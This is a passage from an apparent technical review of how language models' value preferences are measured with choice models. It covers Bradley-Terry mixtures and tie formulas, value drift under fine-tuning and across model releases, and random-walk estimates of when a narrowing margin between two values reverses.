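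Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry orderings. For each comparison, the mixture draws one ordering at random according to fitted weights, and that ordering determines the choice probability. Each ordering also has its own probability of using a coin flip instead, because language models sometimes decline to choose and say they are picking at random.

The measure used to count the orderings equals 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads. On the Moral Machine task, it was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 1.93 for Gemma 3 12B, 3.86 for GPT-OSS 20B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The DeepSeek-R1 figure should be read with caution because it is close to the maximum of five, and in tests on artificial data the method recovered five orderings less accurately than smaller numbers.

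To test prediction, the researchers held out all comparisons of a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most combinations, the mixture predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering, with or without the coin flip. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and populations. Yet five of the seven models had more than one fitted ordering for jokes, so more fitted orderings do not guarantee better predictions.

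Multiple orderings don't explain all the violations either. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering for the Moral Machine but exceeded the expected shortfall by 3.3 points, and OLMo 3 7B needed only one for half-lives but exceeded it by 7.7. Hard comparisons or quirks of particular pairs may be responsible. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish multiple orderings from noise correlated across items.

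A second ordering can also reflect confusion about a fact rather than a second set of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st in its dominant ordering and third in two others with a combined weight of 41%.

If a model contains several orderings, a single margin per pair can be seriously misleading. Suppose honesty beats avoiding harm 90% of the time in one ordering and 10% in another, and each ordering has half the weight. The ordering can change from one answer to the next, so even repeated answers to one prompt would split 50–50, and the check for mixtures of prompts would wrongly indicate indifference. Only the pattern across many pairs can reveal the two orderings.

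If an update shifts the weights to 70% and 30%, the margin rises from 0 to 0.66, just as it did when the prompts changed. This time the model itself has changed, although both of its orderings are the same as before. The single margin still gives the right overall frequency before and after the update, but it doesn't show whether the model has moved slightly away from indifference or now follows one of two strong and opposite priorities more often.

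### Neutral answers

A forced choice also makes a model name a winner when it would otherwise answer "equal" or "it depends". If researchers allow neutral answers, they need a formula with three outcomes. The two best-known formulas each add one parameter to Bradley-Terry. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind both and uses them to train language models.

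Rao and Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge can't perceive differences below a threshold α and declares a tie. If m is the margin uA − uB, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(α − m))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(α + m))

and the remaining probability goes to a neutral answer. In 1970, Davidson instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, with a parameter ν for how common ties are:

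P(A) = exp(m/2) / (exp(m/2) + exp(−m/2) + 2ν)

P(neutral) = 2ν / (exp(m/2) + exp(−m/2) + 2ν)

Under Davidson's formula, the odds of A against B among decisive answers are the same as in Bradley-Terry. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's formula as a two-step decision, first whether there is a tie and then which option wins. Rao and Kupper's formula can't be split up this way.

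The difference matters when researchers discard neutral answers or count them as half a win for each side. The table assumes a true margin of 0.5, with α set to 1.10 and ν to 1. At these values of α and ν, equally matched options tie half the time.

| Formula | Higher value | Neutral | Lower value | Margin if neutral answers are dropped | Margin if they count as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
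| Davidson | 31.6% | 49.2% | 19.2% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Rao and Kupper | 35.5% | 47.7% | 16.8% | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Counting ties as half wins does not distort the ranks. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that, when every pair has equally many comparisons, Davidson's model gives the same order as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie. But half wins distort the margins and can create an apparent change. If an update raises Davidson's ν from 1 to 3, neutral answers increase from 49% to 74%, and the half-win margin falls from 0.25 to 0.13 even though the true margin stays at 0.5.

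A tie model doesn't always fit better than simple rules for handling ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared Davidson's tie model with dropping ties, counting each as half a win for both sides, and counting each as a full win for both sides. Davidson's model fit worst, which the paper describes as unexpected. This is a reason to publish the share of neutral answers at each date along with the margin.

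*Mind the Gap* shows how much neutral answers can affect comparisons between stated preferences (abstract judgements about values) and revealed preferences (choices in dilemmas). The study let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of picking a side. On the abstract questions, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. Gemma 3 4B answered "equal preference" about 70% of the time, while Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "depends".

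The study excluded neutral answers before ranking the values. When Llama 3.1 405B was allowed to answer the abstract questions neutrally, the rank correlation between its stated values and its forced choices in dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Much of the apparent gap between the two therefore seems to have come from forcing the model to take sides on weak preferences. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models dropped to around zero or below. Some models gave so few decisive answers that their rankings of sixteen values were based on little data, so these low correlations don't establish that stated and revealed values conflict.

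The two neutral answers also suggest different causes, with "equal preference" fitting indifference and "depends" fitting a preference that varies with context. But both are only self-reports, and a model that answers "depends" may still choose each option half the time in every specific dilemma. Researchers can check by making the model choose an option on the same prompts.

### Ratings and free answers as a check

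Another possible check on a near-tie is to have the model rate each option separately. Chetvergov and colleagues compared such ratings with forced choices and free answers to the same situations. In the ten configurations that passed all of the study's checks, models chose the response they had rated higher a median of about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. The median was about 70% across all 17 configurations with usable data. Both figures are well above chance, but exceptions were common. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, yet a different response won all eight of its forced comparisons.

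Agreement was weaker for free answers. Each method produced a ranking of ten broad values, and the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. These figures are exploratory because no configuration had enough scorable text in all four sets of situations.

Scoring free text can also create near-ties. FULCRA, one of the study's automatic scorers, detected several values in almost every answer, and the median gap between the two highest scores was 0.00024. A gap that small may reflect how FULCRA spreads its scores rather than any indifference in the model.

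## How training and context change margins

Few studies of training or context publish signed margins. Most report a model's average confidence, the share of its answers that take a side, or ratings from a second model acting as judge. These results can still show whether a rank order changed, and some are detailed enough for readers to check whether a change of scale would explain them.

### More capable models choose more decisively

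Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models available in early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, to choose between outcomes from their set of 500. They compared each model's average confidence in its choices with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models with higher MMLU scores were more confident in their choices on average, and they chose more consistently when the same comparison appeared in a different form.

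A larger scale would produce this result even if the underlying utilities were the same in every model. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study makes that plausible. The scale was about four times as large in Llama 3.1 70B as in Llama 3.1 8B, and twice as large in Qwen 3 14B as in Qwen 3 8B, while risk aversion differed much less.

The same explanation could account for part of a second finding, that the probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell sharply with capability, to below 1% in the largest models. Suppose three values are spaced 0.5 apart. If we draw one choice for each pair, the three choices form a cycle 21% of the time. Multiplying all the margins by four reduces this to 2.8%, although the order and the proportions between the margins stay the same.

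Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, as measured by cosine similarity. Because cosine similarity ignores scale, this result is better evidence that the order or proportions of utilities differ between weak and strong models. Estimation error could still explain some of the difference in similarity. If error makes up 30% of the variance in two weak models' fitted utilities and 5% in two strong models', the fitted utilities would correlate at 0.70 for the weak pair and 0.95 for the strong pair, even if all four models had identical true utilities.

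All of these comparisons are between different models. To find out what training does, researchers have to follow one model through it.

### Supervised fine-tuning copies the stance of its data

*Value Drifts* studies four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. That training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers.

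The test set has 550 questions, 50 on each of eleven topics such as immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. If v(s) is the average probability of stance s on one topic, the change between checkpoints t and t′ is

drift magnitude = v(s) at t′ − v(s) at t

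The second measure describes how early the change happened:

drift time = (steps until v(s) comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value) / (all steps from t to t′)

The researchers fine-tuned each model on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised Llama 3 (3B)'s neutral share by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training (drift time 0.09). Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and support by 0.15.

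The models largely copied the stances in their training data. In WildChat, 72.3% of the examples related to the test questions were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Neither dataset was built to teach values. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

These are shares of three kinds of answer, so they don't rank one value above another or translate directly into margins. Suppose a model supports immigration in 48% of answers, opposes it in 32% and is neutral in the rest. If fine-tuning raises the neutral share by 38 percentage points and shrinks both sides in the same proportion, support falls to 25.2% and opposition to 16.8%. The odds between the two are still 3 to 2, and the margin is still 0.41. A large drift towards neutral can therefore mean that the model takes sides less often but still supports and opposes in the same proportion.

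The Alpaca result is different. Support rose by 0.15 and, since the three changes have to add up to zero, opposition fell by about 0.16, so the margin between them must have moved towards support. A general tendency to agree fits this result better than a change of scale, because the Alpaca models tended towards support across topics. A larger scale could increase support on a topic the model already favoured, but it would also increase opposition on topics where the model leaned against.

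Fine-tuning can also target choice probabilities directly. In a further experiment, Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. For each of 12,746 questions, a larger model answered as six people with profiles drawn from the US census. If p is the share of the six who chose the first outcome and P is the trained model's probability of choosing it, the training minimises

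−p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

along with a second term that limits other changes to the model. The expression is smallest when P equals p. A vote of four to two therefore sets a target margin of ln(4/2), or 0.69, and five to one sets a target of 1.61, while a unanimous vote has no finite target.

After training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of the held-out questions, up from 73.2%, so its preferred outcome must have changed on at least 17.4% of them. A change of scale can't explain this, because it leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged. It is unknown whether the margins reached their targets, because a question counts as agreement whether the model sides with the majority 55% or 95% of the time.

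### Preference data without a contrast in values

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. *Value Drifts* tested three methods for doing this. PPO first trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. DPO and SimPO train the language model directly on the pairs. The table shows the drift magnitudes after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of pairs. Each cell gives the changes in supporting, neutral and opposing answers.

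| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05, −0.05, +0.01 | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.20, −0.18, −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07, −0.13, +0.06 | +0.02, −0.12, +0.10 | +0.01, −0.10, +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.18, −0.17, −0.01 | +0.27, −0.24, −0.03 |

The study describes these changes as minimal or absent. Most of them are small, but SimPO's shift of 0.27 on climate change is about 70% as large as the one WildChat caused. All three methods made neutral answers less common on all three topics. PPO and SimPO turned them into supportive answers, while DPO turned them almost entirely into opposing ones on immigration and climate change.

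Most of the drift times were also low, between 0.14 and 0.42, which the study takes as a sign that any change came early. This is weak evidence when the change is small, because a share that moves by only 0.02 in total may be within the confidence interval of its final extreme almost from the start.

The shifts are probably small because the two answers in a pair usually take the same stance. Preference training, like the Bradley-Terry formula, depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Suppose an answer's reward is the sum of one part for its stance and one for its style. If both answers support immigration, the stance parts cancel out, and the model can learn only about style from the pair. When the researchers estimated the stances in UltraFeedback and a second dataset, HH-RLHF, they found only minor differences within most pairs. The answers differed mainly in length,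 tone and writing style.

To widen the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, researchers had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the data marked the supporting answers as better, and the other marked the opposing answers as better. On immigration, when supporting answers were preferred, DPO raised the support share of Llama 3 (3B) by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When opposing answers were preferred, PPO lowered the support share by only 0.02.

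PPO's lack of effect is at least partly due to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the stances drifted further. SimPO has no such penalty, but its training signal fades once the better answer is sufficiently more probable than the worse one.

With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model towards opposing immigration, but opposition did not become its main stance. The paper gives the drift as 0.46 but labels it a change in support, possibly by mistake. The direction of the shift depended on the labels, which a change of scale cannot explain, so DPO must have changed the balance between the stances.

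*Value Drifts* concludes that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's values and that the usual preference data rarely changes them. It cites a 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

### From one generation to the next

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare generations of models in *Do LLMs Have Values?* using 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They put each question to 106 models against 625 different backgrounds, or about 150,000 queries per model. They then converted the answers into scores on ten basic values, giving each model one value profile per background.

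The study separates three properties that people often confuse:

- Intensity is how far training moves the centre of the cloud.
- Convergence is how tightly the profiles gather around the centre.
- Human proximity is how close the centre is to that of human respondents.

Convergence corresponds roughly to a fall in noise, so it can widen margins without changing the mean utilities. If two values have Thurstone means one unit apart, halving both standard deviations from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of choosing the higher-ranked value from 76% to 92%.

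Zhang and colleagues report that the clouds became denser with each generation of GPT, Qwen and Llama models. They also report that instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, shrank the clouds and moved their centres. The centres moved almost straight towards the human average in Qwen models but in a quite different direction in early Llama models, so more instruction tuning doesn't guarantee more human-like values.

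The study's own figures give only partial support to the claim that clouds become denser.

| Model | Dispersion | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.079 | 0.764 |

GPT-5 has the largest dispersion of the four OpenAI models. Two recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.453) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.480), have the largest in the study. These figures are not a reliable measure of noise, because the researchers measured dispersion on a two-dimensional map of the ten values, made with UMAP, a method that can stretch some distances and compress others.

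The order changed too. GPT-4o's three leading values were stimulation, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and achievement, while GPT-5's were stimulation, hedonism and universalism. A uniform change of scale can't reorder values. However, the study lists the leading values without their scores, so readers can't tell whether hedonism overtook the others by a wide margin or had already been nearly level with them.

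In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of supervised fine-tuning and DPO on two small models. Supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect for 19 of the 20 combinations of model and value. This agrees with *Value Drifts*, although the result may depend on the training data.

### The same ten values in successive releases

Fitted utilities for the same values in successive versions of one model would be the clearest evidence of drift between releases. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* offers rougher evidence. It tests ten models, including older and newer releases from the same developers, on the same set of conflicts. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 6 for how closely it resembled the answer of a person guided by a given value. These ratings are not in log-odds, so differences between them are called gaps here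 rather than margins.

The order of all ten values stayed the same from DeepSeek-V3.2 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so rho and tau are both 1, but the gaps between adjacent values changed.

| Adjacent values | Gap in V3.2 | Gap in V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence over universalism | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Universalism over security | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Security over self-direction | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Self-direction over tradition | 0.38 | 0.49 |
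| Tradition over conformity | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Conformity over stimulation | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| Stimulation over achievement | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Achievement over hedonism | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Hedonism over power | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The single factor that best converts the older scores into the newer ones is 1.01, so the overall spread hardly changed. Some gaps grew and others shrank, so a common factor does not explain the changes.

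Random error might explain these changes, however. The three narrowest gaps, all below 0.05, became wider, which is what regression to the mean would produce in an unchanged model. The scores for benevolence and universalism are each the average of 30 answers, and the gap between them changed by 0.24. Even if individual ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.5, that change would have a standard error of about 0.18, assuming independent answers.

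Other developers' releases did change the rank order. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, one pair swapped, with universalism going from 0.03 above benevolence to 0.13 below it. Between Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max, three pairs swapped. Two of them had not been close in Qwen3-Max, where universalism led security by 0.60 and tradition led conformity by 0.46.

One reason to doubt even these larger changes is that the paper's separate rankings of the ten values for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max under neutral prompts don't match its scores. Two pairs of values are in a different order for GPT-5.2, and four pairs are for Qwen3-Max. The rankings may come from different answers or a different calculation, but the ranking and scores for the same model still disagree more than the scores of two successive releases do.

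### Context that has nothing to do with values

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether unrelated material changes a model's preferences. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a software problem, part of the code and a proposed fix, and then asked which of two outcomes the model preferred. In one version, they revealed the material in ten steps and tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes. For GPT-4o-mini, the slopes of the seven trend lines ranged from −0.06 to 0.07, which the researchers describe as minimal drift.

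Small slopes can add up. If these are changes per step, the two outcomes with the most extreme slopes moved 0.13 relative to each other at each step, or 1.17 over the nine intervals between ten measurements. With Thurstone variances of 1, that would shift an even split between them to 80–20. Most pairs would have moved much less. The test also provides little evidence about near-ties, because seven outcomes picked at random from 500 are unlikely to be neighbours in the order.

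In further checks, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question and relabelled the options. The utilities correlated strongly across the versions. They also correlated above 0.99 across temperatures, even though temperature changes how decisively a model chooses. Because these were Pearson correlations, which ignore scale, the checks support a stable order and stable proportions between the margins but can't rule out a change of scale.

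### Roles, instructions and pressure

Context that concerns the values themselves has much larger effects. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics*, models sometimes answered as a person with a stake in the conflict, such as an official who wants more surveillance. A value's score averaged 2.46 points higher when the role supported it than when the role opposed it. When explicitly instructed to put one value above everything else, models ranked that value first in all 20 cases tested. This included power, which had ranked ninth for GPT-5.2 and last for Qwen3-Max. Both the order and the gaps changed, and a change of scale could not have moved power from last to first. But the models were following instructions, so this is weak evidence about how they would drift without such instructions.

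A more demanding test of context applies pressure by requiring an immediate choice without compromise, but does not name a value to favour. Across the ten models, security rose by an average of 0.58 relative to the other values and hedonism fell by 0.47. Security rose in every model, by between 0.07 (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 1.29 (Qwen3-Max). In all four families with an older and a newer release, pressure raised security less and lowered hedonism more in the newer one, although some of the differences were tiny. If newer models were simply more or less sensitive to pressure, both shifts should have grown or both should have shrunk.

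Reasoning also changes how models respond to context. Zhang and colleagues varied the economic circumstances, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy in the backgrounds they gave the models. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their overall sensitivity fell from 1.58 to 1.39, or 12% (8% in the paper's text). But their sensitivity to risk rose by 13%, so reasoning did not reduce every response by the same factor.

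### A base model and its instruction-tuned version

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* also compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, using the same scenarios, prompts and judge. When a prompt invited criticism of a value, the judge rated the model's attitude to that value from −2 to 2. The score for power went from −0.67 in the base model to −1.35 in the tuned one, and the score for universalism from 0.15 to 0.58. Universalism scored higher than power in both models, but its lead grew from 0.82 to 1.93. The score for power doubled in size, while the one for universalism nearly quadrupled. Because the rating has a true zero, scaling by a common factor would have multiplied both scores equally, so it can't fully explain the wider lead.

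The two versions often moved in opposite directions under pressure. The table shows how each value's relative priority changed and which option represented that value in the prompt.

| Value | Option | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | A | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | A | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | B | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | B | −1.87 | +0.07 |

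In the base model, power's rating rose by 4.84 points relative to universalism's. The largest possible lead on a scale from 1 to 6 is 5 points, so universalism would have stayed ahead only if it had started with a lead of more than 4.84 points. The two values therefore very probably changed places. Four of the five values moved in opposite directions in the two versions, so the versions can't differ only by a common factor.

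The paper suggests that instruction tuning recalibrated how the model sets priorities under pressure, but calls the comparison exploratory because it covers only one pair of models. The order of the options could also explain the result. Power, stimulation and hedonism always come first in the paper's list of conflicts, and the pressure prompt presents the first value as option A. In the base model, all three rose and both values presented as option B fell. A tendency to pick option A regardless of its content would produce the same pattern. Option order can't explain the tuned model's changes as easily, since power rose while stimulation and hedonism fell. Running every conflict in both orders would show how much of the base model's reversal came from option order rather than its priorities.

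## When a narrowing margin leads to a reversal

A signed margin that falls from 0.5 to −0.3 without jumping must pass through zero, so it narrows before the order reverses. This is the main reason to watch margins while the order is still the same. But a narrowing margin doesn't always lead to a reversal, since it can fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and stay there, or widen again.

During training, margins change almost continuously. Each training step alters the model's weights slightly, and the choice probabilities change smoothly with the weights. At a temperature of 0, the answer to a single prompt flips all at once, but an average over hundreds of prompts still changes gradually unless many answers flip at the same time.

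But researchers measure only releases or saved checkpoints, and a margin can cross zero between two of them. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) tracks two internal properties of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, at 19 checkpoints. Both jumped between steps 256 and 512, and the earlier measurements gave little sign of it. These properties concern how the model processes text rather than its values, but the sampling problem is the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, similarly argues that if a capability can appear after a little more training, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model.

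Some updates are large enough to close the margin and reverse the order in one step. In *Value Drifts*, most of the change from supervised fine-tuning came so early that someone who tested only before and after would have seen a single jump. *Geometry of Values* (2026) swaps value orderings without retraining, by adding a ready-made set of changes to a model's weights. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this kept at least 97% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, except on one task in Hindi. This method produces no intermediate model, so there is no narrowing to observe.

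### The chance of reaching zero

For smaller updates, a simple model gives the chance of a reversal. Suppose that each update changes the signed margin by a normally distributed amount, independent of earlier changes. The average change is the drift, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, is the size of a typical step. If the margin is now m and moves continuously, the probability that it touches zero within n updates is

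F = Φ(−(m + μn) / (σ√n)) + exp(−2mμ/σ²) × Φ((μn − m) / (σ√n))

The first term of the formula is the probability that the margin is below zero after the last update. The second is the probability that the margin reaches zero but has recovered by then. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews this formula along with other models of events that happen when a quantity first reaches a boundary. In one application, a strike ends when the distance between the positions of management and labour reaches zero.

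If honesty has a margin of 0.5 over avoiding harm and the margin typically moves by 0.1 per update, a Brownian-motion approximation gives the chance of a reversal within ten updates. Without drift, there is a 5.7% chance that the order is reversed after the tenth update and a 5.7% chance that it reversed earlier and then switched back, for a total of 11.4%. With a drift of −0.03 per update, these chances rise to 26.4% and 11.5%, and the total to 37.8%.

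These totals are too high for a model that changes only at updates, because they include paths that fall below zero and recover between two updates. Dieker and Lagos (2017), in *On the Euler discretization error of Brownian motion about random times*, explain a correction that is also used to price financial contracts whose price is checked only at fixed times. It moves the boundary 0.5826 typical steps further away, which here has the same effect as raising the margin from 0.5 to 0.558.

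| Event within ten updates | No drift | Drift of −0.03 per update |
|---|---|---|
| The margin touches zero, counting movement between updates | 11.4% | 37.8% |
| The margin is below zero after at least one update | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| The margin is below zero after the tenth update | 5.7% | 26.4% |

The middle row shows the chance that users encounter at least one version with the reversed order. The bottom row includes only reversals that are visible when comparing the first and last versions. Without drift, that comparison misses about a quarter of the reversals, because the two values have returned to their original order by the tenth update.

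Under this model, a narrowing margin usually doesn't lead to a reversal. If the margin has halved to 0.25 after five updates, the chance that it falls below zero within the next five is 17% without drift and 37% with drift.

Any such forecast also needs a time limit, because a random walk without drift is certain to reach zero eventually, however large the margin. With a drift of 0.03 away from zero, Lee and Whitmore's formula for an unlimited period gives a 5% chance that a margin of 0.5 ever reaches zero.

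### The margin in typical steps

Without drift, the chance of touching zero depends only on m/(σ√n), the margin divided by the distance that a random walk typically covers in n updates. A larger margin can therefore be more likely to reverse than a smaller one. Over ten updates, a margin of 1.5 has about a 26% chance of reversing at least once in a model whose margins move by 0.5 at each update, while a margin of 0.3 has a less than 0.1% chance in a model whose margins move by 0.03.

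The same ratio predicts whether a lead in sport will last. *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (Clauset, Kogan and Redner, 2015) tested the random walk model on more than 40,000 games. In basketball, the model gives a 10-point lead with just under eight minutes left a 90% chance of lasting, and its estimates were at most 6.2% too high. Under the same model, a value margin has at least a 90% chance of lasting if it is at least 1.645σ√n. With steps of σ = 0.1, that threshold is 0.52 for 10 updates and 1.04 for 40.

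American football fitted the random walk less well. Touchdowns are worth many points, so one or two can erase a lead that looks safe given the average scoring step. Yet small leads were safer than predicted, possibly because one team was often much stronger. Value margins could depart from the model in both ways. An occasional large update would make a margin less safe than the formula predicts, while training that keeps favouring the leading value would make it safer.

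Measurement error makes margins appear to change more than they do, which inflates estimates of the typical step. If the true steps have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each margin is measured with independent error and a standard error of 0.14, the measured changes have a standard deviation of 0.22. To correct for this, the researcher should subtract twice the squared standard error from the variance of the measured changes before using the formula.

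The drift is harder still to estimate. Even with perfect measurements, an 80% chance of detecting a drift of −0.03 per update would require about 87 updates when the typical step is 0.1. But at that rate, a margin of 0.5 reaches zero after about 17 updates on average. Evidence for a trend therefore has to come partly from its cause, such as a training set that keeps rewarding the lower-ranked value.

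### Overtaking several values at once

Ranks can be unstable even when scores are steady. *Stochastic equations and cities* (2023) describes a condition from ranking theory that an item keeps its rank only if its fluctuations are small compared with the gap to the next item. This fits values that move slowly past their neighbours, but a value can also start far from its neighbours and pass them quickly.

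Suppose that creativity, last among the five invented values, gains 0.5 at every update while the other four stay where they are.

| Update | Utility of creativity | Helpfulness over creativity | Honesty over creativity | Rank of creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 1.15 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.65 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.35 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | −0.85 | 0.2 | 2 |
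| 5 | 1.9 | −1.35 | −0.3 | 1 |

Creativity passes helpfulness and privacy in a single update and leads the list two updates later. The margins between the other four values never change, so honesty keeps its lead of 0.5 over avoiding harm. But it loses its larger initial lead of 2.2 over creativity within four to five updates. The time to a reversal depends on the margin divided by the speed at which it closes.

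Adjacent margins are enough to detect a change in order, because the order stays the same as long as every signed adjacent margin is positive. But they don't show how far a value has moved. After the fifth update, four pairs have reversed, but only one of the original adjacent margins is negative. Researchers should therefore also track each value's utility and estimate when a fast-rising value will reach those above it.

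*Dynamics of ranking* (Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues, 2021) covers 30 real rankings, including lists of universities, words, companies and London Underground stations. In most of the lists that items could enter and leave, the items mainly drifted past their neighbours as their scores changed, but in the most volatile lists they mainly made long jumps.

A fixed set of values resembles the closed lists in that study, where no items enter or leave. Those lists were about equally stable at the top and bottom, and most of the movement was in the middle. In the model that Iñiguez and colleagues fitted, the typical spread from diffusion is proportional to √(r(1 − r)), where r is an item's position as a fraction of the list. An item a tenth of the way down spreads 60% as far as one in the middle. Other things being equal, a reversal in the middle of a value order is therefore less surprising than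 one at the top. But because the model uses only ranks, the measured margin between two particular values is better evidence of how surprising their reversal would be than their position is. Iñiguez and colleagues suggest adding the link between scores and ranks to the model.

### When narrowing is informative

Four conditions make a narrowing margin good evidence that a reversal is coming:

- The cause persists, for example because every update adds more training data of the same kind.
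- Each step is small compared with the margin, so that several measurements can show the narrowing before the crossing.
- The scale is stable, or the researcher has divided out any common change.
- The prompts, option orders and temperature are the same at every date.

The scale matters because shrinking all utilities by the same factor narrows every margin without reversing any pair. If later steps in the margin come from changes in utility, a one-off fall in the scale shrinks those steps in the same proportion. Closing the margin then takes as many typical steps as before, so a reversal is no more likely.

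Even neutral text in the prompt may move a margin. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) compared models' choices with and without neutral passages. Neutral text about work raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 percentage points, although the 95% interval (−2.2 to 16.6) includes zero. If real, a shift of that size from an even split would be 0.32 in log-odds, more than half of honesty's lead over avoiding harm.

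A margin can also narrow because it is settling at a new level. Suppose a developer wants honesty to lead avoiding harm by 0.2, and each update closes 30% of the remaining distance. The margin goes from 0.5 to 0.41, 0.35 and 0.30. A straight line through these numbers would reach zero about five updates later, but the margin levels off at 0.2. Once it has, random steps of 0.05 would make it negative after only about two in every thousand updates. If the developer's target is an exact tie, the sign will keep changing at random without any change in priorities.

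Mathematicians call this kind of settling a mean-reverting, or Ornstein–Uhlenbeck, process, and the formula above doesn't apply to it. According to *First-passage time of a Brownian motion* (2023), its first-passage distribution has a known closed form only when the barrier is at zero. That form works for a margin that settles at a tie, but other cases need a simulation.

Noise can easily look like this pull towards a settled level. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models' behaviour diverged at each turn of a conversation. The higher the divergence at one turn, the more it tended to fall at the next, with a rank correlation stronger than −0.7, which the paper takes as support for a restoring force. But independent measurement errors around a constant level would by themselves produce a correlation of about −0.7, through regression to the mean. An unusually wide margin may likewise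 narrow at the second measurement only because of noise.

Opposing prompts can also shrink a trained preference without reversing it. *More Than Just Style* (2026) trained preferences into models and then gave the models prompts that pushed the other way. It counted a trained shift as "retained" if the shift kept its direction relative to the original model. In one task, training raised a Llama model's use of a label from 84.2% to 92.9%, and the opposing prompt lowered it to 89.4%. The shift lost 40% of its size but still counted as retained.

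### Do the warning signs of tipping points apply?

Ecologists and climate scientists look for warnings of tipping points in a system's fluctuations as well as its level. Near some tipping points, the force that returns the system to its resting state weakens, so the system recovers more slowly from disturbances. This is called critical slowing down. As a result, the system's measurements vary more, and successive measurements become more strongly correlated. If value margins behaved this way, their rising variability might warn of a reversal earlier than their size would.

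There is little reason to expect critical slowing down before two values swap rank. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) finds that the standard examples combine a rapid shift, critical slowing down and a bifurcation, a point at which the system's possible resting states change. None of these has to occur when two values are tied. A margin that goes from 0.05 to −0.05 changes about two choices in a hundred, and no restoring force has to weaken in between.

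The statistics of forced choices can also imitate or hide the signal. As a margin falls from 2 to 0, the variance of a single answer rises from 0.10 to 0.25 only because the choice is closer to even, while the standard error of the margin falls. A researcher could therefore find either rising or falling variability near a tie, depending on the measure, and neither result would provide information beyond the margin itself.

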